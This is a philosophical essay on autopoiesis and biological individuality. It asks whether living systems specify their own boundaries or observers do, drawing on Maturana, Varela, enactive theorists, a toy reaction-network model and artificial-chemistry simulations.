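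This position is consistent and has some appeal as advice about disagreement, but it gives less support to the claim that an observer specifies every unity. Putting an assumption in parentheses means we stop relying on it, which doesn't show that it is false. A geometer who proves a theorem without using the parallel postulate hasn't shown that parallel lines meet. Similarly, if biologists can explain the cell without assuming that it exists independently of them, it may still do so. Yet von Glasersfeld quotes a stronger sentence from *Reality*, in which Maturana says that an observer has "no operational basis" for any claim about objects "as if they existed independently of what he or she does". Because that sentence denies that we could have grounds for such a claim, it needs the support of the sceptical argument, not just the parentheses.

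Von Glasersfeld reports that Maturana treats the choice between the two paths as a matter of emotion. If so, someone who prefers the path without parentheses is not mistaken in saying that a cell was a unity before anybody looked. Maturana can decline to take that path, but he can't use the parentheses to prove the claim wrong.

### Distinctions that nobody makes

One passage in the 1980 introduction seems to give the observer a much smaller role. Maturana writes that an operation of distinction also serves as the "prescription" for a procedure that separates a unity from its background, whether an observer or "another entity" carries it out. Two pages earlier, he says that an observer "or its operational equivalent" may pick out different organizations in the same structure.

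Suppose a builder shakes gravel through a sieve with a two-millimetre mesh. She chose the mesh, but the sieve separates the stones by size. A river also sorts sediment by size, without a builder. Where the current slows, it drops coarse gravel first and carries the sand further, and it did this long before there was anyone to see it. If the river counts as another entity, some unities don't need an observer in Maturana's original sense, which requires language.

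The passage can be read more narrowly. "Prescription" suggests that someone has already stated the procedure, so that the river merely does what an observer has described. Maturana also goes on to say that when an observer performs a distinction, the unity exists, strictly speaking, in the observer's cognitive domain, as a description. But that sentence covers only distinctions that observers perform, not those a river performs, and the passage would have no point if only observers could sever a unity from its background.

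An example from *Cognition* fits the broader reading. A dog carries off a slipper to play with, and its owner says it doesn't know what slippers are for. Maturana replies that the dog has made no mistake, and that by its behaviour it "has defined a toy". The dog has no language, so by his definition it is not an observer, yet it has singled out a unity.

On the broader reading, the observer is one of many agents that can carry out a distinction. A unity's existence then doesn't depend on anyone saying anything, so the step from "said by an observer" to "dependent on an observer" has no support left. Unities still depend on the procedure that distinguishes them. A finer sieve would divide the same gravel differently, and Maturana expects that new procedures can produce new unities without end. On this view, no single procedure finds the real divisions. The passage is therefore compatible with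 the existence claim and the frame claim, but it counts against uniqueness unless something about the thing itself favours one procedure over the rest.

Maturana comes close to saying that living systems are a case of this kind. At the end of the same discussion, he writes that autopoiesis characterizes them because it "determines the distinctions that we can perform" when we specify them. On this view, the observer still performs the distinction, but the cell's organization limits which distinctions can succeed.

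## The argument that a living system specifies its own boundary

In the 1972 essay, Maturana and Varela wrote of autopoietic machines that "their operations specify their own boundaries in the processes of self-production" (p. 81). On this view, a cell does more than limit the distinctions an observer can make. They added that such machines have no inputs or outputs. Outside events disturb an autopoietic machine, which either compensates or falls apart.

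The boundary of an allopoietic machine, such as Beer's car, depends on what an observer counts as input and output. Someone who wants cold milk treats the milk in a refrigerator as something the machine acts on, while someone working out how much the refrigerator heats the kitchen treats the milk as part of a box that turns electricity into heat.

Proponents argue that a cell's network of production keeps running at the bottom of a pond, where nobody is observing it. Chemistry therefore determines which molecules take part in the production, including those that form the membrane. Since no observer contributes to this, they conclude that the cell sets its own boundary.

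This would also let both glossary entries be true. Every unity needs an operation of distinction, but on page 94 Maturana and Varela write that in an autopoietic system "its autopoiesis constitutes the operation of distinction that defines it", so the operation starts when the system does. When the reactions of the first cell closed a membrane around themselves, they performed the distinction that made the cell a unity, billions of years before anybody could describe it. By contrast, a set of processes that forms no unity in any space is a system only in our description, where we stipulate its unity.

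According to Maturana and Varela, if the output of any homeostatic machine affects its own input through the surroundings, we are really talking about a larger machine that includes those surroundings. For example, a thermostat switches on a heater, the heater warms the room, and the warm air switches the thermostat off. The machine that holds the temperature steady therefore consists of the thermostat, the heater and the air in the room. We can find this out by following the loop until it closes, without asking what anyone wants the heater for.

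Bacteria growing in milk turn its sugar into acid, which slows their growth. This loop runs through the milk, so the rule seems to make the milk part of the machine. Maturana and Varela can avoid this result by counting only the production of components, because the acid can then disturb the bacteria without being part of them. This restriction is reasonable, but someone has to adopt it before using the chemistry to determine what belongs to the system.

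A boundary can also satisfy the existence claim without being produced by the thing it bounds. The surface of a quartz crystal does not depend on anyone's description, but the crystal does not keep remaking it. Even with the refrigerator, an observer can choose whether to count the milk as part of it, but not whether the door is attached to the cabinet. Maturana and Varela come close to admitting this on page 110, where they say that the organization of some allopoietic machines is "intrinsically different" from that of autopoietic ones, and that we can describe it without mentioning function.

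Self-production matters more for the boundary's uniqueness. Suppose a physicist looks for an abrupt change of material at the edge of a bacterium, while a biochemist looks for the outermost structure that the cell builds and renews. They will end up in much the same place, because the material changes where the cell's reactions keep adding new material. Penicillin provides a check on this. It blocks a late step in building the wall that many bacteria have outside their membrane, and growing bacteria then tend to burst. The boundary fails because the drug interferes with production, not because it cuts the wall. A quartz crystal in the same dish would be unharmed because it doesn't depend on such production to maintain its boundary.

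If production explains the edges that other methods find, that is a reason to give the frame of production priority over others. This only partly answers the sceptic who asked what makes one frame the right one for an object, because even the frame of production can leave two surfaces to choose from. A bacterium such as *Bacillus subtilis* produces both its membrane and its wall, which is about 30 nanometres thick.

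Maturana and Varela deny that the boundary means anything to the cell, though the word "own" might suggest that it does. In their account, the cell separates itself from its surroundings without classifying anything as inside or outside. They write that nothing in a cell specifies what it is not, and that a living system cannot tell disturbances that arise inside it from those that arise outside. If a bacterium runs short of an amino acid, it makes much the same adjustments whether the broth has run out of it or one of the cell's enzymes has failed. Only someone who can see both the cell and the broth knows which has happened.

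### How an observer can be mistaken

On pages 108 and 109, Maturana and Varela say that an observer can be wrong about where a living system ends, which would be impossible if observers simply decided it. They discuss systems made of autopoietic unities that act on one another, such as a flock of starlings. The birds form a flock by spacing themselves and turning together, and because these relations do not produce birds, the flock is not autopoietic. It may seem so at first because it lasts only as long as there are living birds in it, but Maturana and Varela call an observer who takes it for a living thing "mistaken".

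In his preface to Maturana and Varela's essay, Stafford Beer argues that firms, schools, hospitals and whole countries are autopoietic, and therefore alive, because they survive while their appearance and apparent purpose change completely. He says he once read the book solely to check this claim against Maturana and Varela's criteria, though he suspects that at least one of them disagrees or is unsure. Survival isn't enough to pass the test on page 109. A hundred-year-old firm has replaced everyone who worked there when it opened, but it hired the replacements and did not produce them. Beer could answer that the components of a firm are its posts and contracts, which it does produce. The disagreement would then be about what counts as a component.

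Maturana and Varela say that to recognize an autopoietic system properly, an observer must draw its limits "in the same domain in which it specifies them through its autopoiesis". A cell specifies its limits in physical space by making a membrane. A biologist can see the membrane under a microscope, prod it with a needle and dissolve it with detergent, so she can draw the cell's boundary at the membrane.

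Maturana and Varela describe two ways an observer can fail to identify a living system's boundary. An observer who hasn't grasped which relations of production constitute the system may draw a line in a space other than the one where the system exists. Someone who knows a bed of moss only as a green patch on a satellite image, for instance, might trace the limits of the patch. Or the observer's own make-up may prevent him from interacting with the system in the space where it exists, so that he draws no line at all. Even then, they say, he can make claims about the system if he has recognized its organization.

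This concedes much to the view that boundaries are there to be found. A line can be in the wrong domain only if something other than the observer determines the right one. If an observer's limitations can keep him from observing a unity, the unity must exist whether or not he observes it. That is hard to reconcile with Maturana's 1978 claim that an entity does not exist unless someone performs the distinction that specifies it.

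But in the same passage, Maturana and Varela concede that an observer who draws the line elsewhere "defines and operates with a different unity". The green patch is such a unity, with an area and a colour, and the person tracing it is wrong only if he claims to have traced the moss plants. They also call the membrane "one of the boundaries" that a cell's autopoiesis generates, which suggests that there are others. So the facts determine what a given network of production encloses, and people can be wrong about it, but someone who marks off a region in the same place need not be asking about production.

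An observer can probably draw a line in the same domain as the cell, though a remark on page 89 seems to put this in doubt. Maturana and Varela write there that the space an autopoietic system defines can't be described with the dimensions of any other space, so we only ever describe a projection of the system onto the space in which we handle it. But the remark is about what they call autopoietic space, whose dimensions are relations of production. The membrane is also in ordinary physical space, where a biologist can locate it without describing the whole network.

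### Purpose, function and cause

The argument that a cell specifies its own boundary requires that the cell's processes of production occur whether or not anyone observes them. Maturana and Varela attribute many things to the observer, though, and the argument would fail if production were one of them.

On pages 85 and 86 they assign purpose and function to the observer. We might say that the function of a bacterium's flagellum, the rotating filament that drives it through water, is to bring the cell to food. On their account, we say this because we look at the filament and the whole cell together and treat one of the cell's states, being well fed, as the goal. The suggestion of design comes from us, however direct the causal connections between the filament and that state. They conclude that function explains nothing, because the word does not refer to any process in the system.

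The argument that a living system specifies its own boundary does not require the system to aim at maintaining itself. Maturana and Varela say that an autopoietic machine subordinates every change to maintaining its organization, which may suggest a purpose, but we can restate the point without one. A cell that undergoes a change incompatible with its production stops being a cell, so a living cell has undergone only changes that allowed its production to continue.

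Losing causality would be more serious. Maturana says on page xviii that causality belongs to the domain of descriptions, and that we can't take it to operate in the things described. Yet production looks like a causal relation. If an enzyme produces a lipid, then, among other things, the lipid would have formed much more slowly, or not at all, without the enzyme. If causes exist only in descriptions, the same seems true of production, and of any boundary that a network of production specifies.

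Maturana might reply that production is a relation of contiguity, his term for what happens when neighbouring components meet and interact through their properties. Causality, like control, would then be a relation that we read into the whole chain from outside. But in his example of a chain of molecules from A to D, he says that each interaction "triggers" the next, and it is hard to see how triggering differs from causing.

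He could say that "triggers" means only that one event regularly follows another, in the spirit of David Hume, whose attack on causality Beer compares with the essay's attack on purpose. But regular succession is not enough to show what belongs to a cell. Whenever bacteria in a flask make more lipid, the broth becomes cloudier soon afterwards, and the cloudier it is, the more lipid appears in the next hour. The cloudiness makes no lipid, though, because the bacteria cause both. Someone who relied only on succession would have no reason to leave the cloudiness out of the network. Excluding it requires distinguishing between producing something and accompanying it, which is a causal distinction.

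The simplest solution is to reject the remark on page xviii. This would not weaken the essay, since Maturana and Varela write in the essay of "causal connections", "causal transformation" and "causal interactions" without qualification, and Varela was not responsible for the introduction.

Maturana could put objectivity in parentheses and treat the claim that production goes on unobserved as part of an observer's explanation. But this weakens the claim that a cell has an identity independent of observers. It now means that our explanation of a cell mentions no observers, whereas an explanation of what belongs to the refrigerator has to mention somebody who wants cold milk. There is still a real difference between the two cases, but it lies in how we explain them.

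### The six-point key

In the last chapter of the essay, Maturana and Varela say that an adequate theory should tell biologists which relations to look for to find out whether a system is alive. Varela, Maturana and Uribe supplied a procedure, a six-step key, in their 1974 article. Whitaker's *Autopoiesis Checklist* (2001) sets out the steps with commentary. He considers them the most concise statement of the criteria in the core literature, but warns that they are hard to apply without understanding terms such as "component" and "unity".

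| Step | What the observer has to establish | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | By interacting with the unity, one can identify its boundaries. | Nobody can describe it, and there is nothing more to say. |
| 2 | The unity has components. | It is an unanalysable whole, so it is not autopoietic. |
| 3 | The unity is mechanistic: the properties of its components allow them to satisfy the relations that determine how they interact and change. | It is not autopoietic. |
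| 4 | The components of the boundary form it through preferential neighbourhood relations and interactions among themselves, which their own properties determine. | The observer is determining the boundary, not the unity. |
| 5 | Interactions among the unity's components produce the components of the boundary, either from earlier components or from material that enters through the boundary. | It is not autopoietic. |
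| 6 | Such interactions also produce all the other components, except any that are necessary and permanent participants in producing others. Every component takes part in production. | It is not autopoietic. |

Tobacco mosaic virus passes the first four steps but fails the fifth. Its limits are visible under an electron microscope, and it has components: a strand of RNA and about two thousand copies of one protein. The proteins' own properties form the boundary, since they fit against each other and around the RNA, and will assemble into the familiar rod in a test tube. The virus fails the fifth step because the tobacco cell makes these proteins. A county would fail by the fourth step at the latest, because its boundary posts do not line up through interactions with each other.

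The exception in the sixth step is for components such as magnesium ions. Many of a bacterium's enzymes need magnesium, which no chemical reaction could produce because it is an element. The catalyst in the 1974 computer model also needs the exception. But the step leaves the observer to judge what counts as necessary and permanent, even though individual magnesium ions come and go.

An obvious objection to the first step is that the observer must find boundaries before she has established anything about production, and must stop if she finds none. Anything that passes all six steps is therefore something an observer singled out at the start. If the key is supposed to show that some systems specify their own boundaries, it seems to depend on an observer's boundary to do so.

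Part of the answer is that the order in which we discover things can differ from the order in which they depend on each other. A detective has to find a footprint before she can work out who left it, but her finding it did not put it there. The fourth step lets the observer discover that the boundary she began with was only hers. When a unity fails this step, the verdict, as quoted by Whitaker, is that "you are determining its boundaries, not the unity itself". If every boundary were the observer's in the same sense, every unity would fail, and the step could not pick out those that set their own boundaries.

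The objection still has some force, because the key only tests candidates that something else has to supply, and it has no instruction to redraw the boundary when a candidate fails. Suppose a microbiologist starts with a clump of ten bacteria stuck together in slime and takes the outside of the clump as the boundary. If the clump fails, she learns that it is not an autopoietic unity, but she learns nothing about the ten cells inside it, each of which would have passed.

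The later steps depend on the first in another way. In steps 5 and 6 the observer checks whether "components of the unity" produce one another, but which molecules are components depends on where she drew the boundary. So she proposes a collection and then checks whether the interactions within it produce it. This is circular in roughly the way that the equation x = x² is. We can't calculate x from the right-hand side without already knowing x, but we can propose a value and check it. The number 2 fails, while 0 and 1 both pass. Our preferences don't affect the results, but finding that 1 works does not show that it is the only solution. Similarly, when a proposed boundary passes the key, that is evidence that the boundary is more than a stipulation, but not that no other boundary would pass.

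Kliska and Nehaniv question whether a self-producing entity needs a spatial boundary at all. Inspired by dendrites, which are branching, tree-like structures, they built a computer model of a minimal autopoietic system by simulating molecules moving in three dimensions. In a cell, the limit of which components belong to the network coincides with a wall that has an inside and an outside. If a structure with no enclosing surface can keep producing itself, that limit and the wall are distinct. A network of production could determine its own members without building a wall, so the argument that a living system determines its own membership does not by itself establish that it has a surface. Maturana and Varela instead make the surface part of the definition.

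### Self-individuation

Varela later loosened the link between self-production and boundaries. Enactive writers, who explain mind through the way an organism keeps itself going, then turned the idea into a general criterion they call self-individuation. A system meets it if the system's own processes make it an individual, whether or not it has a membrane.

In his 1979 book, Varela defined a wider class of "autonomous", or organizationally closed, systems. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) quotes the definition in full. The processes in such a system must form a network in which they depend on each other to be generated and to continue, and they must make the system a unity that is "recognizable" in the domain where they take place. Whitaker explains that autopoietic systems are the members of this class that also produce their own components.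 The wider definition could therefore cover a nervous system, where neurons depend on each other for their activity but do not manufacture each other.

The first condition in the definition concerns only the processes, but the word "recognizable" in the second allows for an observer who does the recognizing. Varela gave this observer a large role. In a table from his 1979 book, reproduced by Whitaker, he separates two ways of characterizing a system, as autonomous or as under control, and puts "identity" under the first and "input – output" under the second. Both descriptions can apply to one system. He went further in an essay with the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, also first published in 1979 and reprinted as *Systems and Distinctions; Duality and Complementarity* (Goguen and Varela, 1991). They write that the world does not come to us divided into systems and environments, and that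 these are divisions "which we make ourselves" for various purposes.

The two views Varela held in the same year can be reconciled, because an observer can choose whether to look for closure but not whether it is there. Even an observer who needed a brick to be organizationally closed would find no processes in it that depend on one another to continue. It is still unclear how many closed networks an observer would find in something more complicated than a brick, and whether they would all have the same limits.

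Varela, in *The Creative Circle*, illustrates self-individuation with Escher's picture of two hands that draw each other. By doing so, the hands set themselves apart from the rest of the picture, and Varela says their drawing "specifies the conditions under which they can be distinguished". The example is imperfect, since Escher drew both hands. In Varela's account, a system creates the conditions for distinguishing it but need not do the distinguishing itself, so a bacterium doesn't have to be an observer. This agrees with Maturana's view in 1980 that autopoiesis determines which distinctions we can perform.

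Later, Varela said less about the outside observer and more about the organism's own perspective. Varela (1997) describes an organism as a process that constitutes an identity, and says that once a whole unit interacts with its surroundings, there is also a perspective from which things have significance. Sugar matters to a bacterium, but not to a grain of sand, because the bacterium can use it to continue. He presents this as a position open to discussion. In an interview-style account of his work, Varela calls the cell as a whole a "virtual self", which emerges when molecules interact locally in specific ways. Vörös, in *At the Cradle of Things*, argues that the act of distinction connects Varela's early mathematics with his later work on experience, and warns against confusing that act with ready-made distinctions. If Vörös is right, Varela kept the concept of distinction when he gave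 the organism its own perspective.

However, a perspective in this sense does not show where the organism ends. Because sugar matters to a bacterium, we can infer that there is something it matters to, but not whether that something includes the cell wall.

Vernon and colleagues add a condition that biologists can test. They call a system constitutively autonomous if it actively sustains its own existence and identity under precarious conditions, in which it would otherwise cease to exist. Living things are delicate, so stronger forces can break them, and dissipative, so they run down unless they take in energy or matter. The boundary of a growing bacterium does not last long without work, whereas the surface of a crystal can persist without any activity. The bacteria that burst under penicillin are an example of this precariousness.

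Even so, Vernon and colleagues define an operationally closed system as one "that is identified by an observer to be self-contained", meaning that its surroundings can influence it but not control it. They reserve the term "organizational closure" for closed systems that also produce or construct themselves. An observer therefore takes part in identifying the system, but the self-production that makes it constitutively autonomous does not require an observer.

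The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked closely with Varela, is more explicit about this. In *Mind in Life* (2007) he defines an autonomous system by closure, much as Varela did, but adds that what counts as the system in a particular case, and therefore whether it is autonomous, depends on context and interests. This is close to the frame claim. A physiologist interested in digestion and an immunologist interested in infection may start from different processes in the same body, but each can be right or wrong about whether those processes form a closed network and which other processes it includes.

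Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactive theorist, puts more weight on the system. In *The Enactive Conception of Life* (2018) he divides autopoiesis into self-production and self-distinction and argues that they pull in opposite directions. Self-production would go best if the cell were open to every useful flow of matter and energy, but then it would dissolve into its surroundings. The surest way for the cell to stay distinct would be to seal itself off completely, but then it would starve. On this account, the cell manages this conflict between its own requirements with a membrane that lets some substances in and keeps others out. This is a reason to think that the boundary matters to the cell's existence whether or not it matters to anyone's description, but it presupposes that we already know which thing has the two requirements.

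In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argue that a system is an agent only if it defines its own individuality, is an active source of what happens between it and its environment, and regulates this activity according to norms. A thermostat would fail the individuality condition, because whether the heater and the air in the room count as parts of it depends on how we describe the installation, and none of the three keeps the others in existence. A bacterium meets the condition because its reactions depend on one another and on the membrane they build.

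The individuality condition removes the observer's choice only if the processes in a system define a single individual. Suppose an animal's body contained two overlapping closed networks, only one of which included the gut bacteria. Each would define an individual by its own operation, and we could not tell from the animal's chemistry which one was the agent.

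## How the choice of components and processes changes the boundary

Overlapping closed networks are easy to construct, and a model small enough to check by hand shows how they arise. It also shows how the physical barrier and the limits of the production network can differ, although they coincide in Maturana and Varela's standard cell. If the barrier sets the boundary, the system includes whatever the membrane encloses, whereas if the network sets it, the system includes any process that takes part in the production that keeps it going, wherever that process happens.

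### A toy cell

A hypothetical cell has four reactions. Its enzyme E makes the membrane material M, and the membrane keeps the ingredients of E close enough to react. E also helps to make a second enzyme, X, which the cell secretes. Outside the membrane, X turns p, a substance the cell can't absorb, into b, which it can absorb and use to make more M.

| Product | Raw material | What else the reaction needs | Where it happens |
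|---|---|---|---|
| E | a | M | Inside the membrane |
| M | b | E | Inside the membrane |
| X | a | E | Inside the membrane |
| b | p | X | Outside the membrane |

Baker's yeast feeds on sucrose in much the same way. It secretes the enzyme invertase, which splits sucrose outside the cell membrane into glucose and fructose. The cell then takes in these sugars.

Here, a set of reactions is closed if it can keep itself going on what the surroundings supply. Every reaction must get what it needs from the surroundings or from a reaction in the set, and the set must be able to build its raw materials, in one or more steps, from what the surroundings supply. This condition is weaker than Varela's closure, because a set that meets it may contain a reaction that the others could do without.

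Suppose the surroundings supply only a and p. Making E requires M, so any closed set that contains the E reaction must also contain the M reaction. Making M requires b, making b requires X, and making X requires E. Any closed set that contains one of these four reactions must therefore contain all of them. The four together are the only closed set, but the membrane encloses three of them and leaves one outside.

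If the surroundings also supply b, as when someone adds glucose to the yeast's broth, the E and M reactions can keep each other going and form the smallest closed set. Adding the X reaction gives a closed set of three, because E is available to help make X, and adding the b reaction as well gives a closed set of four. The cell is the same as before, but there are now three closed sets instead of one, and the membrane encloses the set of three.

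Whether b counts as supplied is not always obvious. Someone who starts from the membrane may count everything that crosses it as supply, including b that the cell's own X has made. The three enclosed reactions are then closed even in a broth of a and p. The fifth step of the six-point key allows this because it lets a unity make its boundary from material that enters through that boundary. Someone who starts from the reactions may instead count as supply only what the broth would contain without the cell, which excludes b. Both methods are coherent, but the first already uses the membrane to decide what is outside.

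### Closed sets and their unions

Origin-of-life research has its own theory of self-sustaining sets of reactions. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman argued that a sufficiently varied mixture of molecules is likely to contain a set whose members catalyse one another's formation. The crucial requirement is that each member's production is catalysed by some member of the set (von Kamp, 2002, *Self-reproducing entities in an artificial chemistry*). The computer scientist Wim Hordijk and the mathematician Mike Steel turned this idea into a definition that a computer can check. They call a set of reactions a RAF, short for "reflexively autocatalytic and food-generated", if every reaction in it is catalysed by a molecule from the set or from the food supply, and if the set can build all its raw materials from the food. The toy cell's closed sets are RAFs, provided we treat M as a catalyst.

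Combining two closed sets gives another closed set, because each reaction already had everything it needed in the set it came from, and adding other reactions takes none of that away. The same argument works for any number of closed sets, so if a finite list of reactions contains any closed sets, combining them all gives the largest one.

In 2004, Hordijk and Steel published a fast way to find this largest set. The method starts with every reaction, removes any that lacks something it needs, and repeats this until no more can be removed. For example, if the toy cell is in a broth of a and p and a mutation stops it from making X, the method removes the b reaction first, then the M reaction, then the E reaction, leaving none. If the broth also contains b, the method removes only the b reaction, leaving the E and M reactions.

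There may be no single smallest closed set, however. Suppose the toy cell can build its membrane either from M or from a second lipid, N, which E makes from a material c, and that the surroundings supply both b and c. The E and M reactions form one closed set, and the E and N reactions form another. Both are minimal, meaning that neither contains a smaller closed set. They share only the E reaction, which can't continue alone. So the overlap of two closed sets need not be closed, even though their union always is.

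The number of minimal closed sets can grow quickly as reactions are added. Suppose a cell makes ten products in a ring, needing each one to make the next, and has two interchangeable reactions for making each product. A minimal closed set includes one of the two reactions for each product, so the twenty reactions yield 2^10, or 1,024, minimal closed sets.

The proof about unions assumes that reactions don't interfere with one another. In the toy cell, the E and X reactions both use a, so a cell that turned almost all its a into X would soon run out of E, even though the four reactions meet the definition of a closed set. The definition covers which reactions can support one another, but not how fast they run.

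### Choosing among closed sets

Always taking the largest closed set gives one answer for any list of reactions, but often a poor one for biology. Two bacteria at opposite ends of a flask each run a closed set of reactions, so the two together do as well, and so do all the bacteria in the flask. If the two belong to the same strain, they run the same kinds of reaction, so a list of reactions won't show that there are two of them.

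*Some remarks on autocatalysis and autopoiesis* (McMullin, 2000) gives the barrier a role by characterizing autopoiesis roughly as "collective autocatalysis plus spatial individuation". As in Maturana and Varela's definition, the network must itself produce whatever confines it, so a reaction held together by a flask doesn't qualify. McMullin tentatively infers that such a network should be able to separate itself from other networks with the same organization.

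Von Kamp makes a similar point about AlChemy, an artificial chemistry in which Walter Fontana and Leo Buss replaced molecules with mathematical functions that act on one another to produce new functions. Some groups of functions sustain themselves, and a function's form shows whether it belongs to a particular group. But if two copies of the same group existed side by side, it would not show which copy the function belonged to.

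We could also group reactions that would each stop if any of the others stopped, which is close to what Varela meant by closure. Every reaction falls into exactly one group, because if one reaction would stop without a second, and the second would stop without a third, then the first would stop without the third. In the toy cell, all four reactions form a group when the surroundings supply a and p. When the surroundings also supply b, the E and M reactions form a group by themselves.

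This method fails when a cell has backups. If either M or N is enough for the membrane, the E reaction would continue without the M reaction or without the N reaction. By this method it depends on neither, although it would stop if both were missing, and the cell is split into single reactions. Real cells have many backups. In 2006, Tomoya Baba and colleagues tried to delete almost every one of the roughly 4,300 genes of the bacterium *E. coli*, one at a time, and obtained living mutants for 3,985 of them in a rich broth. Some of those genes were dispensable because other genes could do the same job, and others because the broth supplied what they help make.

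We could instead group reactions that actually use one another's products, directly or through other reactions, whether or not they could proceed without them. These groups don't overlap either, and backups are no longer a problem. But the group now includes all four reactions of the toy cell even when the broth contains b, as long as the cell's own X produced some of the b it absorbs.

| How to draw the boundary | Surroundings supply a and p | Surroundings supply a, p and b |
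|---|---|---|
| Everything inside the membrane | E, M, X | E, M, X |
| Smallest closed set | E, M, X, b | E, M |
| Largest closed set | E, M, X, b | E, M, X, b |
| Largest closed set inside the membrane | None | E, M, X |
| Reactions that would each stop without the others | E, M, X, b | E, M |
| Reactions that use one another's products | E, M, X, b | E, M, X, b |

Closure therefore doesn't yield a unique boundary unless someone adds a rule for choosing among closed sets. They must also list the reactions and supplies, and define what it means for one reaction to depend on another. The chemistry then determines the answer, as the frame claim requires. But each method in the table is a reasonable way to answer some question about the cell. For example, working out what a pharmaceutical factory must put in its broth requires the smallest closed set, and counting cells requires the membrane.

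### The substrate, catalyst and link model

In the toy cell, part of the production network lies outside the barrier. Conversely, the barrier in the computer model that Varela, Maturana and Uribe published in 1974 encloses a component that the network doesn't produce.

The model is a grid on which particles move at random between neighbouring positions. Each position contains a particle of substrate, a link, a catalyst or nothing. Two substrate particles near a catalyst can combine into a link without changing the catalyst. Links bond to neighbouring links, with at most two bonds each, to form chains. If a chain closes into a ring around a catalyst, it becomes the membrane of a cell. Links sometimes decay, which opens gaps in the membrane. The catalyst produces free links inside the cell, and one of these may drift into a gap and bond there.

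Substrate can cross the membrane because a link can absorb a substrate particle on one side and release it on the other. Links and catalysts can't cross, so the cell has a definite inside for links, but someone who tracked only the substrate would find no closed barrier.

The 1974 description was incomplete. McMullin (1997) reviewed the published algorithm to reprogram it and found significant discrepancies between the algorithm and the results published with it. McMullin and Varela (1997) then examined unpublished source code from an early version of the model and found an interaction that the article had left out, which they call chain-based bond inhibition. It prevents free links from bonding when they are next to a link that already has two bonds. Without it, the free links inside the cell tend to bond to one another, and because bonded links don't move, they can't reach a gap and repair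 it.

McMullin and Varela found this interaction critical to the cell's persistence. Someone who relied on the published list of processes would have wrongly expected the cell to maintain its boundary. An incomplete list can therefore give the wrong boundary even without any measurement error.

It is doubtful that the cell in the model is autopoietic. The sixth step of the key makes an exception for the catalyst as a permanent participant, but von Kamp thinks this exception contradicts the circular production at the core of the definition, and concludes that the cells in the original model are not autopoietic. If the surroundings supply only substrate, there is no closed set, because nothing makes the catalyst. If we count the catalyst as supplied, the link reaction is closed on its own, since a catalyst can make links with or without a membrane around it. The closed set includes the membrane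 only if we count keeping the links near the gaps as a process, along with making the links.

Von Kamp built an extended version in which catalysts help turn links into more catalysts and whole cells can divide. He considers these cells autopoietic. With substrate as the only supply, the two reactions that make links and catalysts now form the only closed set, because each needs a product of the other, but neither strictly requires a membrane. Von Kamp notes that catalysts might survive in a world filled with substrate and clusters of links too small to enclose anything, though this never happened in his runs. The production network might therefore conceivably continue without cells, even though the cells' own survival depends in part on the membrane.

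A barrier can be defined without separate parts such as links. In *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, Sarti and Citti (2026) describe a cell-like body as a quantity φ that varies over a plane, like the concentration of a chemical. The boundary is the line where φ equals a fixed threshold. One equation governs φ inside the boundary, where φ is at or above the threshold, and another governs it outside. The body is closed when applying the equations to the pattern of φ gives back the same pattern, including its boundary. Sarti and Citti argue that such patterns exist, but say that uniqueness "is not expected, and is not needed".

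In this model, φ obeys a different equation on each side of the threshold, so the threshold is not arbitrary in the way the 500-foot contour line on a mountain is. But Sarti and Citti also offer a version in which one equation gradually gives way to the other. In that version, someone who wants a line has to choose a value within the transition zone.

### Extended autopoiesis

Many organisms depend on processes outside their bodies, as the toy cell depends on the b reaction, and theorists disagree about whether these processes are part of the living system. Virgo, Egbert and Froese (2011), in *The Role of the Spatial Boundary in Autopoiesis*, hold that a spatial boundary distinguishes a living system as a unity in space but does not mark the limits of the processes that make it up. On this extended reading of autopoiesis, the b reaction belongs to the toy cell. Hernández and Vecchi (2019),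 in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, describe an example from this approach, a worm that releases digestive enzymes into its surroundings and takes in the food they break down.

The 1972 essay leaves some room for the extended reading. Its definition refers to a "topological domain" but doesn't use the word "boundary", which appears in the 1974 key. Von Kamp concludes that one can't tell from the essay whether every autopoietic unity needs a shell. According to Virgo (2016), in *Towards an enactive origin of life*, Maturana and Varela give no examples of processes, so he supplies his own list. If the definition doesn't determine which processes to count, two careful readers can apply it to the same worm and disagree about where the worm ends.

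In his 2009 article *Extended Life*, Ezequiel Di Paolo discusses aquatic insects that carry a bubble of air under water, held in place by fine hairs on their bodies. As an insect breathes, the oxygen pressure in the bubble falls below that in the water, so more oxygen diffuses in. The bubble can therefore provide more oxygen than it contained when the insect dived. Di Paolo suggests that this arrangement is so closely connected with the insect's vital functions that we might call the living system itself extended.

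Whether the bubble falls inside the boundary depends on what we count as part of the insect. If a part must be something the insect makes, the bubble is outside, because the insect's metabolism produces neither the oxygen nor the nitrogen in it. If we count processes that sustain one another, the bubble is inside, because oxygen flows into it only while the insect breathes, and under water the insect can keep breathing only while oxygen flows in. At the surface, the atmosphere supplies oxygen directly, so the insect's breathing no longer depends on the bubble, just as the toy cell no longer depends on X in a broth that contains b.

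Villalobos and Razeto-Barry (2020), in *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?*, reject the extended view. They grant that it has some basis in the original theory, which they find excessively disembodied in spirit, but argue that it misinterprets what Maturana and Varela meant by defining living beings as autopoietic. They propose reformulating the theory to give more weight to the body.

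In an earlier article that Hernández and Vecchi quote, Razeto-Barry says that a component can come from outside, provided that the system brings it in and keeps it close enough "to compose a physical unit". This would exclude the worm's enzymes once they have dispersed in the soil. The insect's bubble is harder to classify because it stays outside the cuticle, but the hairs keep it close and it moves with the insect. Even someone who defines the organism by its body may therefore have to decide how closely a thing must be attached to count as part of it.

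Virgo (2019), in *The necessity of extended autopoiesis*, replies that an organism's network and body are distinct. He takes the organism to be the network, which extends beyond the body. On this view, the body is a biological solution to the problem of keeping the organism separate from its environment and from other organisms, and distinctive as an individual.

This elegantly gives the membrane a role without letting it define the system, but it leaves open which organism an outside process belongs to. Most of the glucose that a yeast cell releases from sucrose drifts away, and other cells take it in. In 2011 John Koschwanez and colleagues reported that clumped yeast cells could grow at a sucrose concentration too low for the same number of separate cells to grow. If we follow the network, the cells in such a clump seem to form a single organism, and adding glucose would split it into many.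 We could still use the membranes to count the cells, but then we would be applying the barrier criterion again.

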